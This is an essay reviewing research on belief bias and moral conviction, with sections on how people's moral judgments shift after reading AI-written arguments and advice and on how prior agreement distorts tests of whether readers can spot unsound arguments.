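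Researchers in the syllogism experiments told people to assume the premises were true, so none of the defenses above justifies letting belief influence the answers. Those defenses apply much more strongly to ratings of prose arguments.

### Telling the two apart

When readers judge whether a conclusion follows, any influence from their opinion of the conclusion is bias. When they judge soundness or strength, the test for a low rating is whether they can trace it to something other than the conclusion, and would judge that thing the same way in an argument whose conclusion they liked. The meat-eater who rejects the premise about wrongly produced food has to reject it when the argument is about chocolate as well. A critic who faults a study for comparing neighboring states has to fault other studies that do the same, including those whose results the critic likes.

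Asking people how they would have judged a study if it had come out the other way seems to reduce bias. MacCoun reports that this removed biased assimilation in a 1985 experiment by Lord and colleagues, whereas telling people to be unbiased did not. The comparison is fair only for things readers can inspect, such as a premise, a step in the reasoning or a described method. Readers can reasonably trust an unseen source more or less because of what it asserts, as long as they make that adjustment only once. Two signs that they have made it more than once are that balanced evidence makes them more confident, and that unwelcome evidence from a source with some credibility doesn't change their view at all.

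Researchers can apply the same check with numbers by asking readers how probable they think each premise and the conclusion are. Three premises at 90 percent each have at least a 70 percent chance of all being true. A reader who gives those figures, agrees that the conclusion follows, and still puts the conclusion at 5 percent has not found a fault in the argument.

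## Strong moral conviction and resistance to opposing arguments

Two readers who agree equally with a conclusion can respond differently to a good argument against it. One may see the issue as a practical question, while the other thinks people on the opposite side are doing wrong. Psychologists call the second attitude a moral conviction, and most research suggests that arguments are less likely to change it.

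### Measuring moral conviction

Moral conviction is the degree to which a person holds an attitude as a matter of fundamental right and wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues usually measure it by asking people to rate, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), how much their feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions" and "based on fundamental questions of right and wrong" (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021, *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*).

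Researchers often decide for themselves which issues are moral. In one analysis of the 2004 US presidential election, researchers counted abortion and gay marriage as moral issues and the Iraq war as a nonmoral one, without asking voters whether they agreed. But some people's views on abortion are closer to a preference for having the option, and others follow the teaching of their religious community.

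A strong attitude need not be a moral one. Someone can have an extreme attitude, meaning one far from neutral, such as loathing liver, without minding that other people eat it. People can also care a great deal about where they live, or be certain that the early train is better, without seeing either as a question of right and wrong. And a person can regard eating meat as a serious moral question but be unsure of the answer. Skitka and colleagues report that measures of an attitude's strength, such as its importance, sometimes relate to other variables in the opposite direction from moral conviction, so they advise against using them as substitutes for measures of moral conviction.

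### Why conviction might produce resistance

People tend to experience their moral convictions as facts. In three studies covering 21 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration, people who held a position with more moral conviction were more likely to think it objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and true for all times and cultures (0.44). Someone who thinks it is a fact that capital punishment is wrong will see an argument for capital punishment as an argument for something false and expect to find a mistake in it.

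Compromise also feels wrong to people with strong moral convictions. Skitka and colleagues describe experiments using bargaining games modified to reflect compromises on political issues. Participants who held their position with moral conviction bargained more aggressively and compromised less with someone they thought disagreed with them. Admitting that an opponent has a strong argument is a much smaller concession, but a reader with a strong moral conviction may be reluctant to make it for the same reason.

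Finally, people with strong convictions tend to discount those who disagree with them. They prefer to keep their distance, even sitting farther away in some experiments, and so have little wish to learn from the other side. Authority doesn't sway them much either. After the US Supreme Court ruled on physician-assisted suicide in 2006, people's moral convictions about the issue were a better predictor of whether they accepted the decision than their earlier opinion of the Court. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025), a review that draws on neuroscience, suggests that people may also protect moral beliefs by avoiding information that challenges them. Taber and Lodge's students similarly opened mostly arguments from their own side.

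Most of this evidence is correlational. People who moralize an issue may also know more about it or have more friends who agree with them, and either could make them harder to persuade.

### Experiments on persuasion

One way around this problem is to change whether people think their attitude is moral. *Making It Moral* (Luttrell, 2016) describes two experiments that did this, with 73 undergraduates and 100 adults online. Participants wrote their thoughts about recycling, which a computer program supposedly analyzed. The researchers told a random half that their thoughts reflected moral beliefs and the other half that they reflected practical concerns, whatever they had written. This feedback did not change how favorable people were to recycling. Everyone then read an essay against it, and those told that their thoughts reflected moral beliefs changed their minds less.

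In the first experiment, the essay might have worked better on the "practical" group because its arguments were mostly practical. The second experiment therefore used an essay with both moral and practical arguments, and the result was the same. The two groups had equally favorable attitudes before reading the essay, so how extreme their attitudes were cannot explain the difference. But each group had only 37 to 50 people, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, and significant results from samples this small tend to overstate the true effect.

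People with strong moral convictions may also resist opposing arguments because they are nearly certain of their views, and someone who is nearly certain should move only a little after a good counterargument. But Luttrell and Togans (2021) note that moral conviction still predicts how strongly people hold to an attitude after researchers account for certainty, importance and mixed feelings. This suggests that certainty is not the whole explanation, although people's ratings of their own certainty are a crude measure of the probability they assign to a view.

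People with strong moral convictions do not resist every kind of argument. In Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty's *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (2019), people read arguments against their own view. Moral arguments persuaded them more than nonmoral ones if they held that view on moral grounds, and less if they did not. However, *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* found that moral arguments also made people less willing to compromise.

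All of these experiments measured changes in attitude. *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty, et al., 2018) also examined how people rated the reasons they read, which is closer to belief bias. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then decided again. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than those who read only supporting reasons, but the differences were consistently small. The first decision predicted the final one far better than the reasons did, and whichever reasons people read, they were more likely to keep their decision than to change it. They also rated the reasons for their own choice more favorably. Stanley and colleagues think this biased evaluation at least partly explains their resistance.

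People showed the bias minutes after making a choice about an imaginary case, so it does not require a lifelong conviction. But they presumably chose an option partly because the reasons for it seemed better, so some of the difference in their ratings may reflect the judgment that led to the choice rather than an effect of choosing.

### Approving of one's own bias

Psychologists have usually assumed that people who reason in a biased way don't know it and would correct themselves if they did. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, tested this assumption for beliefs that people consider morally good to hold.

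In their first two studies, 347 Americans considered claims such as "God exists" and "people have free will". They reported whether they believed each claim, how strong their evidence was, and whether believing it would make them a better or more helpful person. People believed 90 percent of the claims they thought their evidence favored and 17 percent of the rest. But among the fifth of claims with the highest moral value, they believed 43 percent of those they thought their evidence didn't favor, and mostly felt justified in doing so.

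A third study, with 1,070 people, used two real papers from the 1990s on tipping in Houston restaurants. The papers used very similar methods, but one reported that white customers tipped more than others and the other reported no difference. Some participants read only the methods and aims, and others also read the results. Reading the results did not change ratings of the paper that found no racial difference, but it lowered the average quality rating of the other paper from 3.84 to 3.49 on a seven-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants who had read about the racial difference also reported being influenced more by their view of what was disrespectful. Across all conditions, 74 percent said this view had influenced them the right amount.

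In another study, with 700 people, 53 percent believed the paper that found a difference and 70 percent believed the other paper. Participants' guesses beforehand had leaned slightly toward a difference, so prior belief cannot explain the gap. Sixty percent said concern for respect had influenced them the right amount. Both percentages include people who reported little or no influence, but the groups that reported more influence were no more critical of it.

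Some of this is defensible. MacCoun argues for demanding more confidence when a mistake would do more harm, and that argument also justifies not accepting the finding of a racial difference. But participants in the tipping study rated the same methods as worse, which his argument does not justify.

Telling readers to set their feelings aside, as Taber and Lodge did, will not reduce bias much if readers think their moral feelings should count. But Cusimano and Lombrozo studied factual beliefs and explicitly excluded moral ones such as "murder is wrong". People may be at least as willing to let their values affect how they judge moral arguments, but their experiments didn't test that.

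### Moral judgments that moved after contact with AI

Two experiments seem to show the opposite of resistance. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontological principles, which put moral rules first, and the other from utilitarian ones, which aim at the greatest overall well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone.

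Lyu and colleagues scored the answers by process dissociation, a method that estimates two tendencies separately. Half of the dilemmas describe a harmful act that would produce a better outcome overall, and half describe a similar act that would not. If R₁ is the share of acts a person rejects when the harm would not pay off, and R₂ the share they reject when it would, then

utilitarian score U = R₁ − R₂

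deontological score D = R₂ / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts whose benefits don't outweigh their harms, and five of the ten whose benefits do, has a U (concern for outcomes) of 0.4 and a D (concern for rules) of about 0.83. The method can therefore measure both concerns in the same person.

The two groups started out alike. Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on D than the other group, and people who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 higher on U. Two weeks later the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. A second study, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on D, and people who talked to the utilitarian one scored 0.67 higher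 on U.

These are large effects, and Lyu and colleagues take their persistence as a sign that people internalized the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered and repeated the answers they gave after talking to the chatbot. The conversations also did not directly test resistance, because each chatbot argued from its own principles whatever the participant thought, and so must often have supported a verdict the participant already favored.

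*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) gave 130 people in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, two well-known dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the switch dilemma, a person can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Participants rated the act from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). The experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a recording of ChatGPT writing a case against it, whichever side they had taken. Participants read the case aloud and rated the act again.

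About 32 percent of people reversed their verdict in the switch dilemma and 37 percent in the footbridge dilemma. In both dilemmas, people who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. In the switch dilemma, so were people who were less confident in their answer. Trust in AI and experience with chatbots made no detectable difference.

Tamura and colleagues had no group that read a counterargument from a human, so the reversals may have little to do with AI. They also had no group that answered twice without reading a counterargument, and some people would have changed their answers anyway. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge the same dilemmas about a week apart without giving them any arguments. Ten percent reversed their verdict on the footbridge dilemma, and 16 and 20 percent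 reversed theirs on two others. Another 12 percent moved onto or off the scale's neutral midpoint in the footbridge case. Tamura and colleagues' participants answered twice in one session, which should have made their answers less likely to drift, so the counterarguments probably did have an effect. Some participants may also have changed their answers because the experimenter seemed to expect it, having reminded them of their verdict and then shown them a case against it.

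### Are dilemmas a special case?

The results may differ from the earlier research because people have not formed moral convictions about these dilemmas. Trolley problems are rarely the subject of campaigns or personal disputes, so readers have no settled position to defend. The finding that less confident people were easier to persuade fits this explanation.

Other evidence fits it less well. Stanley and colleagues also used dilemmas, and reasons had little effect on their participants. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that judgments of dilemmas were about as stable over time as answers to other moral questionnaires. An artificial dilemma may also still engage moral conviction, since many people are deeply convinced that it is wrong to kill an innocent person. Only 35 of Tamura and colleagues' participants initially approved of pushing the man, but 48 reversed their verdict, so at least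 13 went from rejecting the push to approving of it.

The second study by Lyu and colleagues offers a limited test with topics that people do moralize. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies on issues such as abortion, vaccination and gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the deontological chatbot reduced support for nearly all of them by raising participants' deontological scores, with the largest effect for abortion. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. These estimates assume that nothing else links a person's deontological score to their opinion of a policy. Religious belief could easily affect both, so this is weak evidence that the chatbot changed anyone's mind about abortion.

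The results also differ less than they seem to. Stanley and colleagues found that people were more likely to keep their decision than to change it, and 63 to 68 percent of Tamura and colleagues' participants kept theirs. A reversal can be small, because moving from 3 to 4 on a six-point scale counts as one.

People may be easier to persuade about a dilemma like the trolley problem because it sets two of their strong moral convictions against each other. Most people believe both that killing is wrong and that saving lives matters, so a counterargument to either verdict can appeal to something they already believe. An opponent of abortion, by contrast, may see no conviction of comparable weight on the other side. This explanation would fit the finding that moral arguments work better than nonmoral ones against moralized attitudes.

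Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Tamura and colleagues measured moral conviction, so their results cannot show which of these explanations is correct. Researchers could test them by using Skitka's questions to measure participants' moral conviction about both dilemmas and political issues before they read anything, then randomly assigning them an argument from an AI, the same argument from a person, or no argument.

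## How readers respond to moral arguments and advice written by AI

A reader who changes their mind after a chatbot's moral argument may be responding to its reasons, to its conclusion, or to the belief that a machine wrote it. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, chatbots shifted people's moral inclinations, and any of these responses could explain the shift. Belief bias is a response to the conclusion, so researchers need to know what readers thought beforehand to detect it, and many studies of AI advice did not measure this.

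### Does it matter who gives the advice?

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three experiments with everyday dilemmas, which people are more likely to ask a chatbot about than trolley problems. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Each dilemma has an egoistic option, such as taking the $300, and an altruistic one, such as keeping the promise.

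In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher named Frederick Shields. Some people read only altruistic advice and others only egoistic advice. Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. Their answers were 13 to 15 points closer to the egoistic end after egoistic advice than after altruistic advice, and the supposed author made no detectable difference to those answers. But people rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

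Landes and colleagues did not ask these participants for their views before the advice, and every group received advice. The experiment therefore can't show whether the altruistic advice, the egoistic advice, or both changed people's views. It also can't explain the much larger gap in ratings, which averaged 79 out of 100 for the altruistic advice and 39 for the egoistic advice. Breaking a promise to an uncle for $100 may be hard to defend well, but readers may also have rated the altruistic advice higher because they already agreed with its conclusions.

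The second experiment did record people's views before they saw any advice. Each of 490 participants judged one of two dilemmas, helped test a system called AdviceAI, and then judged the dilemma again with AdviceAI's advice. AdviceAI was GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either useful or useless answers during the test. For example, when one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless version at −33 and the useful one at 38. For the second judgment, everyone received sensible advice taken from the first experiment. The table shows how far the researchers' statistical model estimated that their answers moved on the 100-point scale.

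| Final advice | After useful answers | After useless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 6 points toward altruistic | 11 points toward altruistic |
| Egoistic | 18 points toward egoistic | 18 points toward egoistic |

AdviceAI's record made no detectable difference to how much its advice persuaded people, though the estimate could be off by about 10 points, so there may be a modest effect. After a single piece of sensible advice, the average rating of the useless version rose to about zero. People seem to have judged each of AdviceAI's answers separately.

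The egoistic advice shifted people's answers further than the altruistic advice did, even though people rated AdviceAI as better and more trustworthy when it gave altruistic advice. Most of them probably leaned toward the altruistic option to begin with, as participants in the third experiment did. If so, the egoistic advice went against most readers' initial views, which left more room for their answers to shift. People in Guess and Coppock's experiment were also influenced by material they rated poorly, since they learned from studies they had given low ratings. Landes and colleagues used people's first answers to measure how far those answers shifted, but did not report whether people who started on different sides rated the same advice differently, which would have tested for belief bias.

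Author labels seem to affect which of two pieces of advice people choose. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. They had GPT-4 answer the same letters in a similar style. One group of participants saw only the letters and preferred to get advice from an AI for 27 percent of them. A second group saw both answers with their true authors and found the AI's more useful 47 percent of the time. A third group saw both answers without labels and chose the AI's 54 percent of the time.

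The last two groups differed only in the label, which lowered the AI's share by about 7 percentage points. The jump from 27 to 47 percent is harder to interpret because the researchers also changed the question, from which source people would prefer to which advice was more useful. They report no measure of what participants thought the letter writers should do. Random assignment should have given the groups similar opinions, so this doesn't undermine the finding about labels, but it leaves open why people preferred one answer to another. If GPT-4 and Appiah recommended different things, some participants may have picked the recommendation they agreed with.

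### When readers guess the author

Outside experiments, readers often have to guess whether a machine wrote something. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) examined how such guesses relate to agreement. The researchers collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two models in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. Each answer gave a yes or no verdict and a short justification. Another 230 people then read about 45 answers each, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They earned 5 cents for each correct guess.

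People guessed correctly 64 percent of the time for the older model and 71 percent for the newer one. They relied partly on surface features, taking long answers without typos or first-person pronouns as signs of AI. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add a few typos, accuracy fell below 60 percent but stayed above chance. These models date from 2022, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well people would recognize current ones.

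Participants agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had written them. This held for trivial choices and for moral dilemmas, although in the most emotionally charged dilemmas the difference was clear for only one of the two models. Garcia and colleagues describe this as an anti-AI bias. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, unlike the labels in Meincke and colleagues' study, so agreement could have influenced beliefs about authorship instead. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, Garcia and colleagues suggested that people might agree with an answer first and then credit it to a human, to avoid the discomfort of siding with a machine.

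Some of their other results fit that explanation. Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", predicted that participants would disagree with a justification. In the answers rewritten to look human, such words also predicted that participants would attribute the answer to AI. The 2024 version reported that the models favored sacrificing one person to save several more often than people did, but the 2026 paper found that they did not. Participants may therefore have been relying on a stereotype that machines are calculating. A reader who rejects pushing a man off a bridge could dislike an argument for it and suspect that AI wrote it.

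Garcia and colleagues did not ask these readers for their own verdicts before showing them the answers, so some of the apparent bias against AI may be ordinary disagreement with the conclusion. With those verdicts, they could have compared answers that a reader was equally likely to agree with and checked whether believing an AI wrote an answer still lowered agreement.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

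If neither the AI's label nor its record explains why people followed its advice in the experiments by Landes and colleagues, the reasons it gave might. Their third experiment tested this with 663 people. Everyone first got useful answers from AdviceAI and then one of three versions of egoistic advice about their dilemma. One version gave the good reasons from the earlier experiments. Another recommended the egoistic option and then restated the facts at similar length. The third gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

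Advice without reasons moved people's answers 7 points toward the egoistic option. Advice with good reasons moved them about 10 points, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. Advice with absurd reasons moved them 7 points away from the egoistic option. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and recommend interpreting it cautiously. They also cite a 2026 study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, in which a recommendation from ChatGPT about a sacrificial dilemma was as persuasive without a justification as with one.

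Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI advice as long as it seems good enough. Deferring means accepting a claim because someone made it rather than because one sees the reasons for it. Many philosophers find moral deference troubling, since a person who thinks eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so doesn't understand why it might be wrong. The participants mostly didn't see themselves as deferring. They tended to reject the idea that the AI's recommendation was itself a reason to change their answer, and those who read good reasons reported more rethinking than those who read none.

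The experiment is weaker evidence against the influence of reasons than it first seems. It could not rule out that good reasons helped by a few points. In the second experiment, the same egoistic advice, also given after useful answers, had moved people 18 points, so the effect of the advice varied more between experiments than between good reasons and none. Participants could also have supplied the missing reasons themselves, since the main argument for selling the laptop online is that it brings in another $100, and the version without reasons mentioned both prices. Reasons that readers had not thought of might have made more difference. Some of the 7-point change may also have come from thinking about the dilemma again, since no group answered twice without advice.

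The results with absurd reasons show that people were reading the advice, but magical laptops are a much easier flaw to notice than a missing premise. Prior agreement may also matter. On average, participants started 25 points on the altruistic side of the scale's midpoint, so the absurd reasons supported a conclusion that most of them already doubted. Belief bias predicts that people who favored the egoistic option from the start would have been more forgiving, but the researchers did not report separate results for them.

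### When the AI reaches the verdict readers prefer

Several studies have found that people rate AI's moral reasoning above that of humans. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared explanations from a GPT model with explanations from ordinary people, then compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to a news report in The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas from the column without knowing who had written it. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and saw no significant difference in nuance.

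Hiding the author removes any bias for or against machines, but it doesn't remove belief bias. A reader who thinks a letter writer should forgive her sister will probably rate advice to forgive as more "morally correct", whatever reasons come with it. In the first comparison, people also agreed with the GPT model's verdicts more often than with other people's, and this alone might have raised their ratings of its explanations. Press accounts of the research don't mention whether raters were asked what they thought before reading. Without asking, researchers can't tell whether a model reasons better or reaches popular conclusions more often.

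Writing style may also affect how readers rate AI-generated moral arguments. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university students without knowing the source. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on several qualities, including intelligence and trustworthiness. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this advantage to how the model writes.

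Garcia and colleagues' results weakly suggest that verdicts affect which answers readers prefer. When the answers were grouped by who actually wrote them, participants preferred the human answers about trivial choices and the AI answers about emotionally charged dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge. The preference for AI answers was statistically reliable only for the newer model, which approved of such acts less often than the human writers did. Most people reject these acts, so more readers would have liked the newer model's answers even if its justifications were no better. The study's agreement measure averaged agreement with the verdict and with the justification, so it can't separate the two.

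Prior opinion may also limit how much advice can do. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on the wording of the question, and its advice influenced Americans' judgments. The results cover only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say afterward who had advised them and what the advice was. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* repeated the experiment in Japan and added a control group that got no advice. ChatGPT's advice swayed judgments about diverting a trolley with a switch, which about half of the control group approved of. It had no effect on judgments about pushing a man off a bridge, which most of the control group rejected.

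The Japanese study used a control group that received no advice, so it measured prior agreement for the group as a whole but not for each reader. Its result also seems to conflict with that of Tamura and colleagues, whose Japanese participants often reversed their verdicts on the same bridge dilemma. But each of those participants read a case against their own answer.

Liu and Moore (2022), in *A Bayesian Multilevel Analysis of Belief Alignment Effect Predicting Human Moral Intuitions*, tested whether people accept an AI's verdict when it suits their politics. The AI in their scenarios was a statistical system that flagged unusual patterns, such as a loan manager often rejecting same-sex couples or a judge often ruling against companies in pollution cases. It gave no arguments. The researchers expected the first kind of verdict to appeal to liberals and the second to conservatives. In two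 experiments, with 202 and 302 people, participants rated whether the flagged person should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgment and whether the AI was being fair.

In 2022, researchers found that people were more willing to have someone investigated when an AI's verdict suited their politics, but did not trust the AI more or think it fairer. This held after the researchers accounted for general attitudes toward AI. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) later added a third experiment, for a total of 804 people, and concluded that trust and perceived fairness also depended partly on whether the verdict fitted people's beliefs. The evidence that agreement affects people's willingness to act on a verdict but not their trust in the AI is therefore weaker than it first seemed.

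The first two experiments inferred prior agreement from participants' general politics, and the third asked about the issues themselves. Even if prior agreement is measured well, its effect on willingness to investigate might not be a bias. Someone who sees nothing wrong with ruling against polluters has a reason not to investigate the judge, even if the AI counted the rulings correctly. An effect on trust in the AI is harder to justify, because the accuracy of the count doesn't depend on anyone's politics. But some participants may have taken "the AI's judgment" to include the suggestion that the judge had done something wrong.

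Research on persuasion more generally suggests why a welcome conclusion might make people trust a source. In *Recognizing and Trusting Persuasion Agents*, Tito Grillo and Cristiane Pizzutti report three studies of how people judge a persuader with an ulterior motive. People usually trust a persuader less once they notice such a motive. Grillo and Pizzutti found that prior attitudes did not affect how well people noticed the attempt to persuade, but did affect how they responded to it. People who heard a message against their existing views trusted the persuader less because of the motive, while those who heard a message supporting their views noticed the motive but trusted the persuader anyway. In PsyPost's *Persuasive messages with ulterior motives are more effective*, the researchers explain this as a way for people to protect their sense of who they are.

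They did not study AI, and readers may not think of a chatbot as having motives. If the pattern carries over to AI, telling readers that an AI wrote an argument to persuade them would make them warier mainly of arguments they already reject.

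## How prior agreement distorts tests of whether readers can spot unsound AI arguments

In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, participants may have moved away from the absurd advice because they noticed the absurdity or because they already doubted its conclusion. Any test of whether readers can spot bad arguments has this problem if readers' prior agreement with the conclusions differs between the good and bad arguments. The test can then overestimate or underestimate readers' skill.

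### Two worked cases

Readers who cannot tell sound arguments from unsound ones can still appear to have some skill if they like the conclusions of more of the sound ones. Suppose such readers accept 70 percent of arguments whose conclusions they like and 40 percent of the rest. A researcher shows them 100 sound and 100 unsound arguments, and they happen to like the conclusions of 80 of the sound ones and 20 of the unsound ones. They accept 56 + 8 = 64 of the sound arguments and 14 + 32 = 46 of the unsound ones. The researcher wrongly concludes from the 18-point gap that they have some skill.

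Prior agreement can hide readers' skill at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Suppose readers accept 80 percent of sound arguments and 60 percent of unsound ones when they like the conclusion, and 50 and 30 percent when they don't. Their skill, measured as the gap between the two rates, is 20 points either way. But if a test has 100 arguments of each kind, and readers like the conclusions of 20 sound arguments and 80 unsound ones, they accept 16 + 40 = 56 sound arguments and 48 + 6 = 54 unsound ones. Their skill then seems to be 2 points.

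| Readers | Sound arguments with liked conclusions | Unsound arguments with liked conclusions | Sound accepted | Unsound accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 80% | 20% | 64% | 46% | 18 points |
| No skill | 50% | 50% | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| Skill of 20 points | 80% | 20% | 74% | 36% | 38 points |
| Skill of 20 points | 50% | 50% | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| Skill of 20 points | 20% | 80% | 56% | 54% | 2 points |

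All five rows follow one formula:

apparent gap = real gap + B × (Lₛ − Lᵤ)

B is how much more often readers accept an argument when they like its conclusion (30 points in both cases). Lₛ and Lᵤ are the shares of sound and unsound arguments with liked conclusions. The formula is exact if the real gap is the same for liked and disliked conclusions. The error disappears if readers have no belief bias or if the two shares are equal. Recruiting more readers doesn't reduce the error.

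Calculating d' from the overall acceptance rates doesn't remove the distortion either. The same skilled readers have a d' of 1.00 in the third row and 0.05 in the last. Signal detection theory separates skill from a general readiness to accept arguments, but these readers accept some arguments more readily than others, and the two sets contain these arguments in different proportions.

### Where the imbalance comes from

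Readers agree with different conclusions, so the same set of arguments can be balanced for one sample and lopsided for another. Suppose that 80 percent of the sound arguments and 20 percent of the unsound ones reach liberal conclusions, and that readers accept an argument 30 points more often when they agree with its conclusion. Liberals who could not tell sound arguments from unsound ones would still accept the sound ones 18 points more often, and conservatives with the same lack of skill would accept them 18 points less often. A sample that was 70 percent liberal would accept the sound ones about 7 points more often. In an evenly divided sample these effects would cancel out in the overall average, but a researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that liberals were good judges of arguments and conservatives were worse than chance.

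The choice of raters also matters when researchers use ratings to decide which arguments are good. In *The Moral Debater* (2022), six people judged computer-generated, morally framed arguments. Their agreement, measured with Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.29 for all six, 0.35 for the liberals and 0.51 for the conservatives. W tends to be higher in smaller groups even when people answer at random, so these figures are weak evidence that raters agree more with raters who share their politics.

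The model that writes the arguments can also cause an imbalance. Developers train many models to refuse some requests, so a researcher may get a full argument for one side of an issue and a hedged one for the other. The quality may differ too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) compared arguments for and against what it calls a model's prior beliefs. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued in line with those beliefs. But when an AI judge compared pairs of arguments, it more often chose the ones against those beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. A researcher therefore has to check which side a model argues better.

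Finally, the choice of flawed arguments can distort the test. If a researcher asks a model for "a bad argument" without naming the conclusion, the model chooses the conclusion. Researchers who check the arguments by hand may themselves pass a weak one as sound because they agree with its conclusion. Textbook fallacies often have silly conclusions, which a reader can reject without finding the fallacy.

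### Early evidence from online debates

Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, used debates between people to show how much a reader's views can matter. They collected 67,315 debates from debate.org, a website where users could vote on who had argued better and list their political and religious views. They trained simple statistical models to predict individual votes. Some models used only whether the voter shared a debater's ideology, some used only features of the language, such as length, politeness or links, and some used both.

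For political debates between a liberal and a conservative, the models predicted which debater a voter would give more points. For religious debates, they predicted which debater had convinced a voter, using only voters who had changed their minds. The table shows how often the best model of each kind was right.

| What the model used | Political debates | Religious debates |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common answer | 51% | 56% |
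| Language only | 60% | 65% |
| Shared ideology only | 80% | 65% |
| Shared ideology and language | 82% | 66% |

Features like politeness and length are a poor measure of argument quality, so the 60 percent does not show that quality hardly matters. But a model that knows only the text must make the same prediction for every voter in a debate, and voters disagree. Durmus and Cardie calculated that no such model could be right more than about 75 percent of the time on the political debates, so even a perfect measure of the text would have predicted votes less accurately than shared ideology did. In the religious debates, though, language alone predicted votes as well as shared ideology did.

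Taking ideology into account also changed which language features seemed to matter. In the religious debates, personal pronouns helped predict which debater had convinced a voter when the model used only the text, but not when it also used the voter's religion. A researcher who ignored voters' religion could have concluded that personal pronouns persuade people.

These results have limits as evidence of belief bias. Voters could see the debaters' profiles, so they may have supported the person rather than the argument. They also chose which debates to vote on, and the points covered conduct and spelling as well as the arguments. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) later modeled an argument's general popularity separately from how much it divides audiences. Including popularity improved its predictions of votes, but the paper also concluded that prior beliefs strongly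 affect the outcome.

### Balancing the arguments

The most reliable remedy is to make the two shares in the formula equal. A researcher can write a good and a flawed argument for each side of an issue and show each reader one of the four texts at random. Good and flawed arguments will then be equally likely to reach a conclusion the reader agrees with, whatever the reader's politics.

A sound argument has a true conclusion, so researchers cannot write sound arguments both for and against a claim such as "eating meat from industrial farms is wrong." They can instead vary validity, for example by writing a complete argument for each side and then removing a premise from one copy of each. This tests whether readers notice a missing step, but not whether they notice a false moral premise, which researchers would have trouble identifying anyway. Researchers can also vary how strong the arguments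 are, but the evidence for one side may be better.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) gave participants advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five and attributed it to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral advisor. Each verdict appeared both with and without reasons, so a preference for one verdict could not be mistaken for an effect of the reasons. Participants also had to identify the advice and the advisor afterward. Excluding people who fail such a check can undo this balance, since readers may be more likely to misremember advice they disliked.

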